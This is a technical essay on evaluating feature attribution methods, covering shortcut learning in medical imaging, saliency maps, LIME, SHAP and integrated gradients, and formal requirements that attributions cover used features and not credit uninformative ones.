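# Two requirements for feature attributions: covering the features a model uses and not highlighting features that carry no information

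## What feature attributions are for and how they can mislead

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score meant to show how much that feature matters to the model's prediction or performance. People use these scores to check whether a model reaches its answers for acceptable reasons. The many methods for computing them rest on different ideas of what it means for a feature to matter, so it is hard to say when a set of scores is wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) proposed two requirements in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* The scores should not miss features that the model uses, and the share of the scores that falls on features unrelated to the right answer should shrink to zero as the model becomes more accurate.

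### The X-ray with a timestamp

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. One model might sort X-ray images into those that show cancer and those that do not. Engineers train it on images for which they already have the right answer, called the label (here "cancer" or "no cancer"), and adjust the numbers until the model's outputs match the labels. The features are the separate pieces of the input, usually the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Before training, the engineers also set aside some labelled images. The fraction of these that the model later gets right is its accuracy on held-out data, which is an estimate of how well it will do on new patients.

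In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the images come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre contributes many more cancer cases and prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of each image. A model that predicts cancer whenever it finds a timestamp will be right much of the time without using any medical information. Held-out accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the held-out images come from the same two places and follow the same timestamp pattern. The problem appears when a third hospital that uses timestamps differently installs the system.

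Zhou and colleagues invented this example, but a similar real one exists. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from both institutions together, while ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861. Within each institution, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. On images from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

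A separate network correctly identified the source of images from each of the two institutions more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps for that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital, so the cue was not confined to a single mark such as the token or a timestamp.

Engineers who already suspect that a model relies on the timestamp can check without an attribution, by comparing its predictions on the same images with and without the stamp. But nobody can list every such artefact in advance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) collects cases from medical imaging in which models relied on the type of scanner, text markers, chest drains or a surgeon's marks on the skin. Engineers therefore usually train the model first, then compute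 attribution scores for its predictions, draw them over the image as a heat map (a "saliency map"), and have a person look for bright spots where no medical signal should be.

Feature attributions have helped find real faults in models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 the same way as several published systems, and found that half of the predictive performance disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. Their saliency maps frequently highlighted the laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body and which differed in style between the positive and negative collections. To confirm that the networks used these markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed more than when they swapped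 random patches of the same size.

### Two ways for a map to mislead

If the cancer model relies on the timestamp in the top-left corner, a map that highlights the lung but not that corner hides the fault, and the inspector approves a model that will fail elsewhere.

Suppose instead that the model uses only medical signs and ignores the corner. If the map highlights the corner anyway, the inspector will distrust a sound model or spend weeks cleaning data unnecessarily. A highlighted region that the model doesn't use can also look reasonable. If it is the tumour, for example, the inspector will probably be reassured.

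The same map can be right for one model and wrong for another. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a model trained on the stamped images could use the timestamp or rely only on medical features, and an attribution should highlight the timestamp only if the model uses it. An inspector who sees a dark corner on the map, and has no other information, cannot tell which of the two models she has.

Experiments have found both errors. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some image models to rely on an artificial signal, such as a hospital tag on a radiograph, and others not to. They counted a model as reliant if adding the signal to an image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. The four attribution methods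 they tried could pick out a visible tag when the researchers knew what to look for. The methods did worse when the signal was a blurred background, and they tended to highlight the signal even in models that did not rely on it. In a study with 200 participants, those who did not know about the signal in advance could not detect the reliance with any of the kinds of explanation provided. This is discouraging because an inspector who already knows about the signal can test for it directly.

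### The main families of method

The simplest attribution scores come from gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. A pixel ranks higher if a tiny change to it would move the class score more. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for every pixel.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), scores features without access to the model's internals. It removes parts of one input at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum whose weights become the scores. The paper tests LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. Words such as "Posting"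 and "Host" received high scores. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction as the payoff. Each feature receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

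Many language models compute numbers called attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the summary of the text that the model uses to make its prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, warned against reading these weights as importance scores. For one negative film review, they could shift the weight from "waste" to "was" and leave the prediction essentially unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each weight as a standalone unit, detached from the rest of the model, which computes it.

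Rationale models select words as part of making a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a model in which one part selects a few words from a text, called the rationale, and a second part predicts from those words alone. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the rationale might be the phrase about the beer's colour. Each word is either included in the rationale or left out.

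These methods measure different things, so they can rank features differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The survey concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. SHAP, for instance, requires a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent, and the scores depend on that decision.

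### Why agreement with an expert proves little

When methods disagree, showing the maps to doctors and keeping the method whose maps look right to them cannot settle which method is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain why in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separate *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Human judgement measures plausibility, since people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

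A doctor and a model can both answer "cancer" for the same image, the doctor because of the tumour and the model because of the timestamp in the corner. A correct map of the features the model used would highlight the timestamp, which would look absurd to the doctor. A panel of doctors asked to choose between this map and one that highlights the tumour would reasonably choose the tumour map because it matches their own reasoning, even though it is wrong about the model.

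An attribution can also improve users' decisions without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their results improve. But a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge given no explanation.

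Appeals to human agreement are still common, including in the papers that introduced the methods. Lundberg and Lee recommended SHAP partly because user studies found it closer to human intuition, and Jacovi and Goldberg list that paper among those that conflate the two properties. Lei and colleagues compared their rationales with sentences that people had marked as relevant, and reported that 96% of the words selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences about appearance. The second part of their model does predict from the selected words alone, but the 96% measures agreement with readers. Zhou and colleagues also cite SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient map that its inventors proposed as an improvement because it gives cleaner pictures, although it is not clear why a correct map should be smooth.

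Attribution maps for medical scans can all look reasonable yet differ considerably in how well they track the model. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ask that an explanation identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others, which rules out both errors in the timestamp example. They compared several methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they display, every method that explains a particular class highlighted the lesion. They then removed patches of the scans, highest-scoring first, and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell. On their summary measure, where lower means a faster fall, the two best of these methods scored 0.336 and the others between about 0.41 and 0.45, compared with 0.512 for removing patches in random order.

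Such tests also have weaknesses. The ranking of the methods changed with how Poolpol and colleagues removed the patches, and their classifier was right only 57% of the time. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every proxy relies on assumptions. Zhou and colleagues address this problem by changing the data so that they know in advance which features an accurate model must use.

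### A constraint on every definition

Knowing which features a model used does not determine their exact attribution scores. Zhou and colleagues accept that these scores may depend on axioms, that is, on which definition of attribution one adopts. For example, nobody can say that the timestamp deserves 70% of the total rather than 60% without first choosing a definition. But Zhou and colleagues hold that attributions must have some properties if people are to use them to learn how a model decides, check that its reasoning is sound, and correct it if it is not. LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, they write, but an explanation from either method would be clearly bad if it gave high scores to features "completely ignored by the model".

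The sentence uses "if" to describe a result that would count as a failure under either definition. It is not an experimental finding or a claim that LIME or SHAP in fact highlights ignored features. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer can show different numbers in the same room without either being wrong, but either one is broken if its reading rises while the room cools. Whether LIME and SHAP meet the constraint depends on how each of them computes its scores.

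"Completely ignored" is also a strong condition. A pixel meets it only if changing the pixel's value never changes the model's output, whatever the rest of the image contains. The timestamp doesn't meet it in a model that relies on the timestamp, even if the timestamp is irrelevant to medicine. Neither does a white border added to images at random, if the border shifts the model's prediction. The border carries no information about cancer, but the model still uses it. Whether it should receive a score depends on whether the scores are supposed to explain the model's predictions or its accuracy.

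## The two requirements in exact terms

To state the two requirements exactly, we need to define what it means for a model to use a feature, which is a property of the model, and what it means for a feature to carry information about the label, which is a property of the data.

### Used, ignored and independent features

Write x for the value of one feature, z for the values of all the other features, and f(x, z) for the model's output. The model ignores the feature if

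f(x, z) = f(x′, z) for every pair of values x and x′ and for every z.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call such a feature a dummy. The model uses the feature if the equation fails for even one pair of its values at one setting of the other features. An engineer could in principle check this by running inputs through the model, without any labels. The definition also covers inputs that never occur in practice, so a corner pixel that changes the output only on images no scanner would produce still counts as used.

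Labels come in with the next two definitions. Write Y for the label of a randomly chosen case, X for the feature and Z for all its other features. The feature is independent of the label if

P(Y | X) = P(Y),

so that learning its value leaves the probability of each label unchanged. It is conditionally independent of the label given the other features if

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z),

so that someone who already knows every other feature learns nothing more from this one.

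Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat these as separate senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and give examples in which they come apart. In one of them, two features are exact copies of each other, the label equals their common value, and the model outputs their average. Each copy is conditionally independent of the label given the other, because the other already settles the answer. The model nevertheless uses both: if the second copy stays at 0 and the first goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. (The data contain no case in which the copies differ, but the definition of a used feature doesn't depend on that.)

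A feature can be independent of the label without being conditionally independent of it given the other features. If the label records whether two fair coin flips differ, each flip alone is independent of the label, but the two together determine it.

### Two older axioms

Attribution researchers had rules of this kind before 2021. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used axioms because they found that experiments could not separate three sources of error: the experimenter's artificial inputs, a flawed model, and a flawed attribution method. If a heat map highlights a rib, the method may be at fault, or the model may be relying on the rib.

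"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" includes an axiom, Sensitivity(b), that a feature always receives a score of zero if the model's function does not depend on it. The axiom comes from Friedman (2004), who called it Dummy in work on how to share the cost of a joint project. In that setting, a participant whose demands never affect the cost pays nothing.

Their other sensitivity axiom, Sensitivity(a), works in the opposite direction. It uses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. If the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score.

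Gradients break this rule, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a network that has a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and only x can have caused the change. But the function is flat around 2, so the gradient there is zero, and so is the score. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to x at that point, but it is the wrong quantity for explaining why the output is 1 instead of 0.

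Flat regions like this one also occur in ordinary classifiers. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradient maps for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the maps were close to zero for the images it classified correctly with the most confidence.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this problem. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2. The distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

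Sensitivity(a) is a fairly weak guarantee, because most inputs differ from the baseline in many features. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The Shapley rule behind SHAP, applied with the same baseline, gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The model uses both features, since setting either one to 0 would lower the output to 0. A method can therefore satisfy both axioms and still give a score of 0 to a feature the model uses.

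### Coverage and the attribution share

Zhou and colleagues go further than Sensitivity(a) and require that an explanation miss none of the features of fundamental importance to the model. They write F_C for the set of these features and take it to contain every feature the model uses. This is the coverage requirement. To measure it they compute an attribution share. If sᵢ is the score of feature i, the share of a set of features F is

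Attr%(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the features in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all features).

If four features have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1, the absolute values add up to 10, and the first two features have a 70% share. The absolute values matter because a feature that pushes strongly against a prediction also influences it, and because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. Since F_C contains everything the model uses, Zhou and colleagues expect Attr%(F_C) to be close to 1.

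*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses nearly the same ratio, called relevance mass accuracy, and *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attributions on time series, includes it among its measures.

Any share of the attribution that falls outside F_C falls on features the model ignores. A value of Attr%(F_C) near 1 therefore means that ignored features receive almost nothing, which is the dummy axiom with some tolerance. The coverage requirement can still fail, because some used features may receive nothing. For example, if a model relies on all 502 pixels of a watermark and a map puts its entire score on one of them, Attr%(F_C) is 100%, although the map misses the other 501 pixels.

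*XAI-TRIS* (2023) adopts a version of the ratio partly because it does not penalize an explanation for omitting some of the important pixels. The benchmark defines these pixels by how the researchers generated the data, and a model may legitimately use only some of them. The choice is sensible when nobody knows which of the informative pixels the model uses, but it means that a high ratio cannot show that an attribution has found everything the model relies on.

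A low share can mislead too. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Zhou and colleagues use, has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the model uses 502 of them, about 1%, and the attribution gives each of these a score of 1. Suppose it gives each of the other 49,674 pixels a score of 0.01. The small scores add up to 496.74, so

Attr%(F_C) = 502 / (502 + 496.74) ≈ 50%.

On a heat map, the watermark would be a hundred times as bright as anything else, and a person would find it at once. Yet measured by attribution share, half of the explanation is in the wrong place. The attribution share would reach 91% only if the scores on the ignored pixels fell to 0.001 each, and 99% only if they fell to about 0.0001.

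*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* pairs the ratio with a measure based on ranks. It takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the true region contains and calculates the percentage that lie inside the region, which is 100% here. The better measure depends on how people use the scores. In this example, someone who adds them up by region and concludes that half the decision came from the background will be badly wrong, but someone who looks for bright spots won't be misled. A map with equal scores everywhere would give the watermark a share of only 1%, so 50% is far from failure.

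### Precision and recall

Some methods select k features without giving graded scores. A rationale model, for example, determines how many words to select. An engineer can also turn graded scores into a selection by choosing k and keeping the k highest-scoring features. The selection may miss features that matter if k is too small, or include many that don't if k is too large.

For a selection F of k features, Zhou and colleagues use two measures from information retrieval:

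precision = |F ∩ F_C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ F_C| / |F_C|

Here the bars denote the number of features in a set, and F ∩ F_C is the set of selected features that the model uses. Precision is the fraction of selected features that the model uses, and recall is the fraction of used features that are selected.

Suppose a model uses 8 of the 100 words in a review. An explanation that selects all 100 words misses nothing, so its recall is 1. It is still worthless, because selecting every word would give a recall of 1 for any model on any review. Only its precision, which is 0.08, shows the problem. An explanation that selects 4 of the 8 used words and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

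Selecting every word maximises recall, which matches the wording of the coverage requirement more closely than Attr% does. Zhou and colleagues describe it as an easy way to make Attr% equal to 1, but that does not quite fit their formula. If every selected word scores 1 and every other word 0, Attr%(F_C) equals the precision, so selecting the whole review gives 8%.

The highest possible recall and precision depend on k. When the model uses 8 words, a selection of 4 can have a recall of at most 0.5, and a selection of 20 can have a precision of at most 0.4. At k = 8, the two measures are equal. A fair comparison between methods has to use the same k or measure each result against the best possible score for its k.

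*AttributionLab* (2023) compares attributions with a set of features designed to matter, and combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. In one setting, it ranks eight methods by F1 and by two common tests, which insert or delete features in order of their attribution scores and measure how the model responds. LIME ranked first on F1. Integrated gradients ranked seventh on F1 but first on both other tests. The rank correlation with F1 was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In this setting, the insertion and deletion tests, which can be run without knowing which features matter, were poor substitutes for F1.

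### The white border and the decline requirement

Zhou and colleagues write F_N for features independent of the label. They require Attr%(F_N) to fall to 0 as the model's performance rises. They do not require it to be 0 throughout, and the random white border example shows why.

Suppose a mediocre model gives a patient a 45% probability of cancer when the X-ray has no border and a 55% probability when it has one. The border changes the prediction from "no cancer" to "cancer", so an attribution that explains this prediction must highlight the border to meet the coverage requirement. In this model, the border belongs to both F_C and F_N.

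An attribution that explains the model's accuracy, by contrast, should give the border no credit, because over many patients the border does not help the model find the right answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply the requirement against highlighting uninformative features first of all to methods that "study features contributing to the performance".

Permutation importance is a method of this sort. As Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) describe in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, it shuffles one feature's values among the cases, runs the model again, and takes the drop in accuracy as the feature's score. If people added a border to images at random, shuffling it produces a different set of images with the same statistical make-up. Accuracy therefore stays the same on average, and the border's expected score is zero however strongly the model reacts to it.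 A method that explains single predictions should give the same border a substantial score in the same model, and both scores are correct even though they disagree.

Methods that explain predictions are subject to the requirement only in the limit where the model has improved so much that it no longer reacts to the border at all. The border is then an ignored feature, and the dummy axiom already requires its score to be zero.

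*cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses a stricter rule, the "statistical association property", under which a feature independent of the label scores zero even if the model uses it. An explanation of the mediocre model's prediction would violate this rule by including the border. So would a nonzero score for a suppressor, which is a feature that helps only by letting the model remove noise from another feature.

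### How accuracy limits the use of the border

Zhou and colleagues justify the decline by observing that any reliance on F_N harms performance, so a better model must be less "distracted" by it. They do not say how much a model with a given accuracy can rely on F_N. The short calculation below is not in their paper.

It needs a stronger assumption than independence of the label. The feature must be independent of the label and all other features jointly:

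P(Y, X, Z) = P(X) · P(Y, Z).

This holds when a coin toss decides which images receive a border. Strobl and colleagues give the same formula as the condition under which shuffling a feature leaves the data statistically unchanged. They also present it as equivalent to X being independent of Y and of Z separately, but that is not enough. In the example with two coin flips, each flip is independent of the other and of the label, but not of the two together.

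Let a be the model's accuracy. Take a labelled image, toss the coin again to decide about the border, and run the model on the new version. Because the border is independent of everything else, the new images have the same distribution as the old ones, and the model is again right with probability a. Now suppose the prediction has changed. The label is still the same, and two different predictions cannot both match it, so at least one of them is wrong. Changed predictions are therefore no more common than errors before the new toss and errors after it put together:

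P(prediction changes) ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − a) = 2(1 − a).

At 95% accuracy, redrawing the border can change at most 10% of the predictions. The limit is 2% at 99% accuracy and half at 75%, and there is no limit at 50%.

The bound is close to the best possible. For example, if 5% of the images have a border, a model that is always right on images without a border and always wrong on images with one has an accuracy of 95%. A new toss changes the prediction whenever exactly one of the two versions has a border, which happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases.

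Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved a similar result about pairs of models. If one model has an error rate R on the training data and another's is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most a fraction 2R + ε of the cases. In one of their examples, two classifiers that are each wrong on 25 of 100 points disagree on 50, which is the limit. The border calculation compares a model with itself on redrawn inputs, so ε is zero.

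The factor of 2 affects an argument that Zhou and colleagues make in a footnote. They accept that features outside F_C could distract a model with over 95% accuracy, but consider the distraction small because it can cause errors on at most 5% of inputs. That limit on errors is correct, but almost twice as many predictions can depend on the border, since the border may also have made some of the correct predictions correct.

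### When the labels are noisy

Accuracy understates how good a model is when some labels are wrong. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, illustrate this with eight pictures collected from the web under the label "chihuahua", four of which show muffins. A classifier that recognises every dog and every muffin agrees with only half the labels.

Suppose that random errors flip 20% of the cancer labels. A model that always predicted the true diagnosis would then match the recorded labels only 80% of the time. For a model with 77% accuracy, the bound 2(1 − a) allows the border to change up to 46% of the predictions, which is a very weak restriction. But the model is only three points below the best attainable accuracy, and this gap is more informative than the bound.

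Toner and Storkey give the formula that connects the two error rates. If there are c classes and random flips affect a fraction η of the labels, then

noisy error = clean error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η.

With two classes and η = 0.2, this becomes 0.23 = clean error × 0.6 + 0.2, so the clean error is 5% and the model gets about 95% of the true diagnoses right. The factor is 0.6 because a wrong diagnosis disagrees with the recorded label 80% of the time, matching a flipped label otherwise, while a correct one disagrees 20% of the time. Each mistake therefore adds 0.8 − 0.2 to the expected number of disagreements. If the border is jointly independent of the true diagnoses and the other features, the earlier argument applies to the true diagnoses, and a new toss can change at most 10% of the predictions.

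For two classes the general form is

P(prediction changes) ≤ 2(a* − a) / (1 − 2η),

where a* = 1 − η is the best attainable accuracy. The same gap of three points permits more distraction as the labels get worse. With 40% of the labels wrong, a model at 57% is still three points below the best, but its clean error is 15% and the limit on changed predictions is 30%.

With random flips, the correct diagnosis remains the better guess for every image, but real cases can be more ambiguous. Suppose that 90% of the images settle the diagnosis and the remaining 10% leave it at exactly even odds. The best attainable accuracy is then 95%. A model can reach it while using the border to decide every ambiguous case, because no rule does better than guessing on those. If half of the images have a border, a new coin toss for each image's border changes 5% of this model's predictions.

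### From changed predictions to scores

A limit on changed predictions does not by itself limit Attr%(F_N). Consider a model whose estimated probability of cancer is

0.5 + 0.25m + 0.2b,

where m is 1 if the image shows a tumour and −1 if it does not, and b is 1 or −1 depending on a coin toss for the border. Patients with a tumour receive 0.95 or 0.55, and patients without one receive 0.45 or 0.05. If the model predicts cancer above 0.5, it is always right, and redrawing the border never changes a prediction. Yet the border moves the probability by almost as much as the tumour does. A gradient gives the two features scores of 0.25 and 0.2, and so, up to sign, does any method that simply divides the sum into its terms. The border's share is 0.2/0.45, or 44%, in a model with perfect accuracy.

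Part of the problem is that accuracy is a crude measure of performance, since it depends only on which side of 0.5 a probability falls. Logarithmic loss, which most classifiers minimise in training, also depends on how confident the model was. It is lowest only when the model outputs the true probabilities, and under joint independence those do not depend on the border. So as a model approaches the lowest attainable logarithmic loss, the border's effect on its probabilities must shrink, even in ambiguous cases. The decline requirement is therefore much easier to defend when performance is measured by logarithmic loss than by accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues use in their experiments.

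Even a tiny effect on the output can produce a large score. If a feature contributes 0.001 × sin(10,000x), it never moves the output by more than 0.002, but its gradient can be as large as 10. The share also depends on the other features' scores. When a confident model is on the flat part of its function, all gradients may be close to zero, and most of their small total can fall on the border. If every score is exactly zero, as with the saturated function above, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. Thousands of negligible scores can also add up to half of the total, as in the watermark calculation.

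The coin toss makes the presence of the border independent of the patient. But if the border covers part of the X-ray, the pixels along the edge show anatomy whenever the border is absent, and the model may have good reason to use them. Some of the score on those pixels may then reflect anatomy, such as the patient's ribs.

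## What LIME does with used and ignored features

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the values that LIME's scores converge to as it runs the model on more altered versions of the input. They analyzed the default version for tables of numbers, so their results show which of the two requirements that version meets.

### The algorithm for tables

For example, an analyst might want to explain a bank model's estimate of the probability that a particular applicant will repay a loan. LIME does this in five steps.

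1. It cuts the range of each feature into p bins that hold equal shares of the training data. With the default of four bins, the lowest income bin holds the poorest quarter of past applicants.
2. It creates artificial applicants. For each feature separately, it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve.
3. For each feature j, it records zⱼ = 1 if the artificial applicant falls into the same bin as the real one, and zⱼ = 0 otherwise.
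4. It gives each artificial applicant a weight of exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of features whose bins differ and ν is the bandwidth. A small ν makes the weight fall quickly as m grows.
5. It runs the model on all the artificial applicants and fits the sum β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d to the outputs, counting each applicant according to its weight. The coefficient βⱼ is the score of feature j.

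The LIME library's documentation gives defaults of 5,000 samples and a bandwidth of 0.75√d for d features. With this bandwidth, an artificial applicant who differs from the real one in every feature has a weight of exp(−d / 1.125d) ≈ 0.41, however many features there are. An exact match has a weight of 1, so LIME is only weakly local for tabular data.

If the fit has no penalty term, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the limiting score simplifies to

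βⱼ = (average output when feature j is in the same bin) − (average output when it is in another bin),

where both averages use the weights from step 4. The score for income compares artificial applicants in the real applicant's income bin with those in the other three.

### Why an ignored feature scores zero

Suppose the model uses income and ignores age. Older people in the training data may well earn more, but LIME draws each feature independently, so artificial applicants in one age bin have the same mix of incomes as those in any other. The weights preserve this balance because exp(−m / 2ν²) is a product with one factor per feature. The two averages in the formula are therefore equal, so age gets a score of zero.

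This result, Proposition 9 of the paper, means that tabular LIME satisfies the dummy axiom in the limit of many samples. It holds for any bounded model, however complicated, if the applicant lies within the range of the training data. Garreau and von Luxburg tested it with a nonlinear model of wine quality that did not use the last six features of the data. Those six features scored zero, apart from sampling noise.

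Independent sampling also produces people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. If age affects the model's output only in such cases, it can still receive a score. That score is correct by the definition of a used feature, but an analyst who cares only about real applicants may find it misleading.

### How too few samples bring back false scores

In a real run, the two averages differ slightly by chance. Let s be the standard deviation of the part of the model's output that the fitted sum fails to reproduce. With n samples, four bins and nearly equal weights, the score of an ignored feature has a standard deviation of about

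s × √(16 / 3n) ≈ 2.3s / √n.

Suppose the model uses one feature, which scores 1, and s is 0.5. With 5,000 samples, a typical ignored feature gets a score of about 0.013, positive or negative. The sizes of nine such scores add up to about 0.12, which leaves the used feature with an attribution share of 90%. With 99 ignored features, its share is only 44%, although it still scores far higher than any other feature. Four times as many samples would halve the false scores.

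An analyst can detect this noise by running LIME several times with different random samples, since a false score will keep changing size and sign. The theory is little help in choosing the number of samples, n. For ten features and four bins, the convergence theorem in "Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME" requires more than 2 × 10¹⁶ samples, but in the paper's experiments the scores from 5,000 samples already clustered around the predicted values.

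### When a used feature scores zero

The coverage requirement is harder to meet. In an earlier paper, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a simplified LIME whose weights depend on the actual distance between a sample and the input. They applied it to the model

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

on data with ten features. At a bandwidth of ν = 1, the scores were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and 0 for the other eight. The eight zeros are correct. But the model depends equally strongly on the first two features, and their scores differ by a factor of almost three. At ν = 0.53, the second feature's score vanished while the first feature kept a nonzero score.

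To see why, write ξ for the feature's value in the input, m for the midpoint of its bin, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the sampled values. The score is zero when

ν² = σ² (ξ − m) / (m − μ).

The right-hand side must be positive, so this can happen only if the bin's midpoint lies between the overall mean μ and the input's value ξ. As the bandwidth ν grows, the centre of the weighted samples then moves from near ξ towards μ, and at one bandwidth it is at the midpoint. At that bandwidth, the samples are symmetric around the midpoint, and the feature has the same average value inside the bin as outside it. A linear model's average output is also the same in both groups, so the difference between them is zero.

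For example, if the samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third of four bins runs from 0 to 0.674, with its midpoint at 0.337. An input value of 0.432 then gives ν² = 0.095 / 0.337 = 0.28, so the score is zero at a bandwidth of ν = 0.53 and has the opposite sign at smaller bandwidths.

The default version does not have this particular problem. Its weights depend only on which bins match, and for a linear model with slope λⱼ the score becomes

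βⱼ = λⱼ × (mean of the input's bin − average of the other bins' means).

The score no longer depends on the bandwidth, but the choice of bins can still bring it close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg took data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the middle. With four bins, a linear model's features received clearly nonzero scores. With five, the bin means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the input falls into the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the other four. All the scores were then close to zero, whatever the model's slopes.

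Four bins can fail too if the data are skewed, as incomes usually are. Suppose the sampled incomes average 10, 20, 40 and 90 thousand in the four bins. For an applicant in the third bin, the other three average (10 + 20 + 90) / 3 = 40 thousand, the same as her own bin. LIME then gives income a score of zero for her in every linear model, even one that uses only income.

Interactions between features cause a different kind of failure. Suppose a model uses two yes/no features, each "yes" for half of the people, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is "yes" and 0 otherwise. For a person with two "no" answers, changing either answer moves the output from 0 to 1. But averaged over both values of the second feature, the first has almost no effect. At the default bandwidth, the limiting formula gives each used feature a score of −0.22 if the data contain only these two features, −0.044 if they contain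 ten and −0.0044 if they contain a hundred. The scores shrink because the default bandwidth grows with the number of features, including those the model ignores. With a hundred features and 5,000 samples, a typical false score is about 0.01, so an analyst could not tell the two used features from the rest.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear near the input, and suggested reporting how well the fitted sum matches the model. The LIME library returns R², the fraction of the variation in the model's outputs that the sum reproduces. In the yes/no example with a hundred features, R² would be close to zero, so the analyst should disregard the scores.

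For nonlinear models, the bandwidth also matters in the default version. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a model on wine data and found that one feature's score changed sign as the bandwidth varied. They also found large scores where the model is flat. In their example, a model of two features has constant output except for a bump in one region. If an input is far from the bump but in the same bin as the bump for the first feature, that feature gets a high score. The model uses the feature somewhere, so the score does not break the dummy axiom, but it gives little information about the model's behaviour near the input.

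### Penalties and short lists

LIME uses ridge regression by default, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients and so pulls all scores towards zero. With 5,000 samples and the default λ = 1, Garreau and von Luxburg found practically no difference from a fit without a penalty. At λ = 1,000, the scores were visibly smaller.

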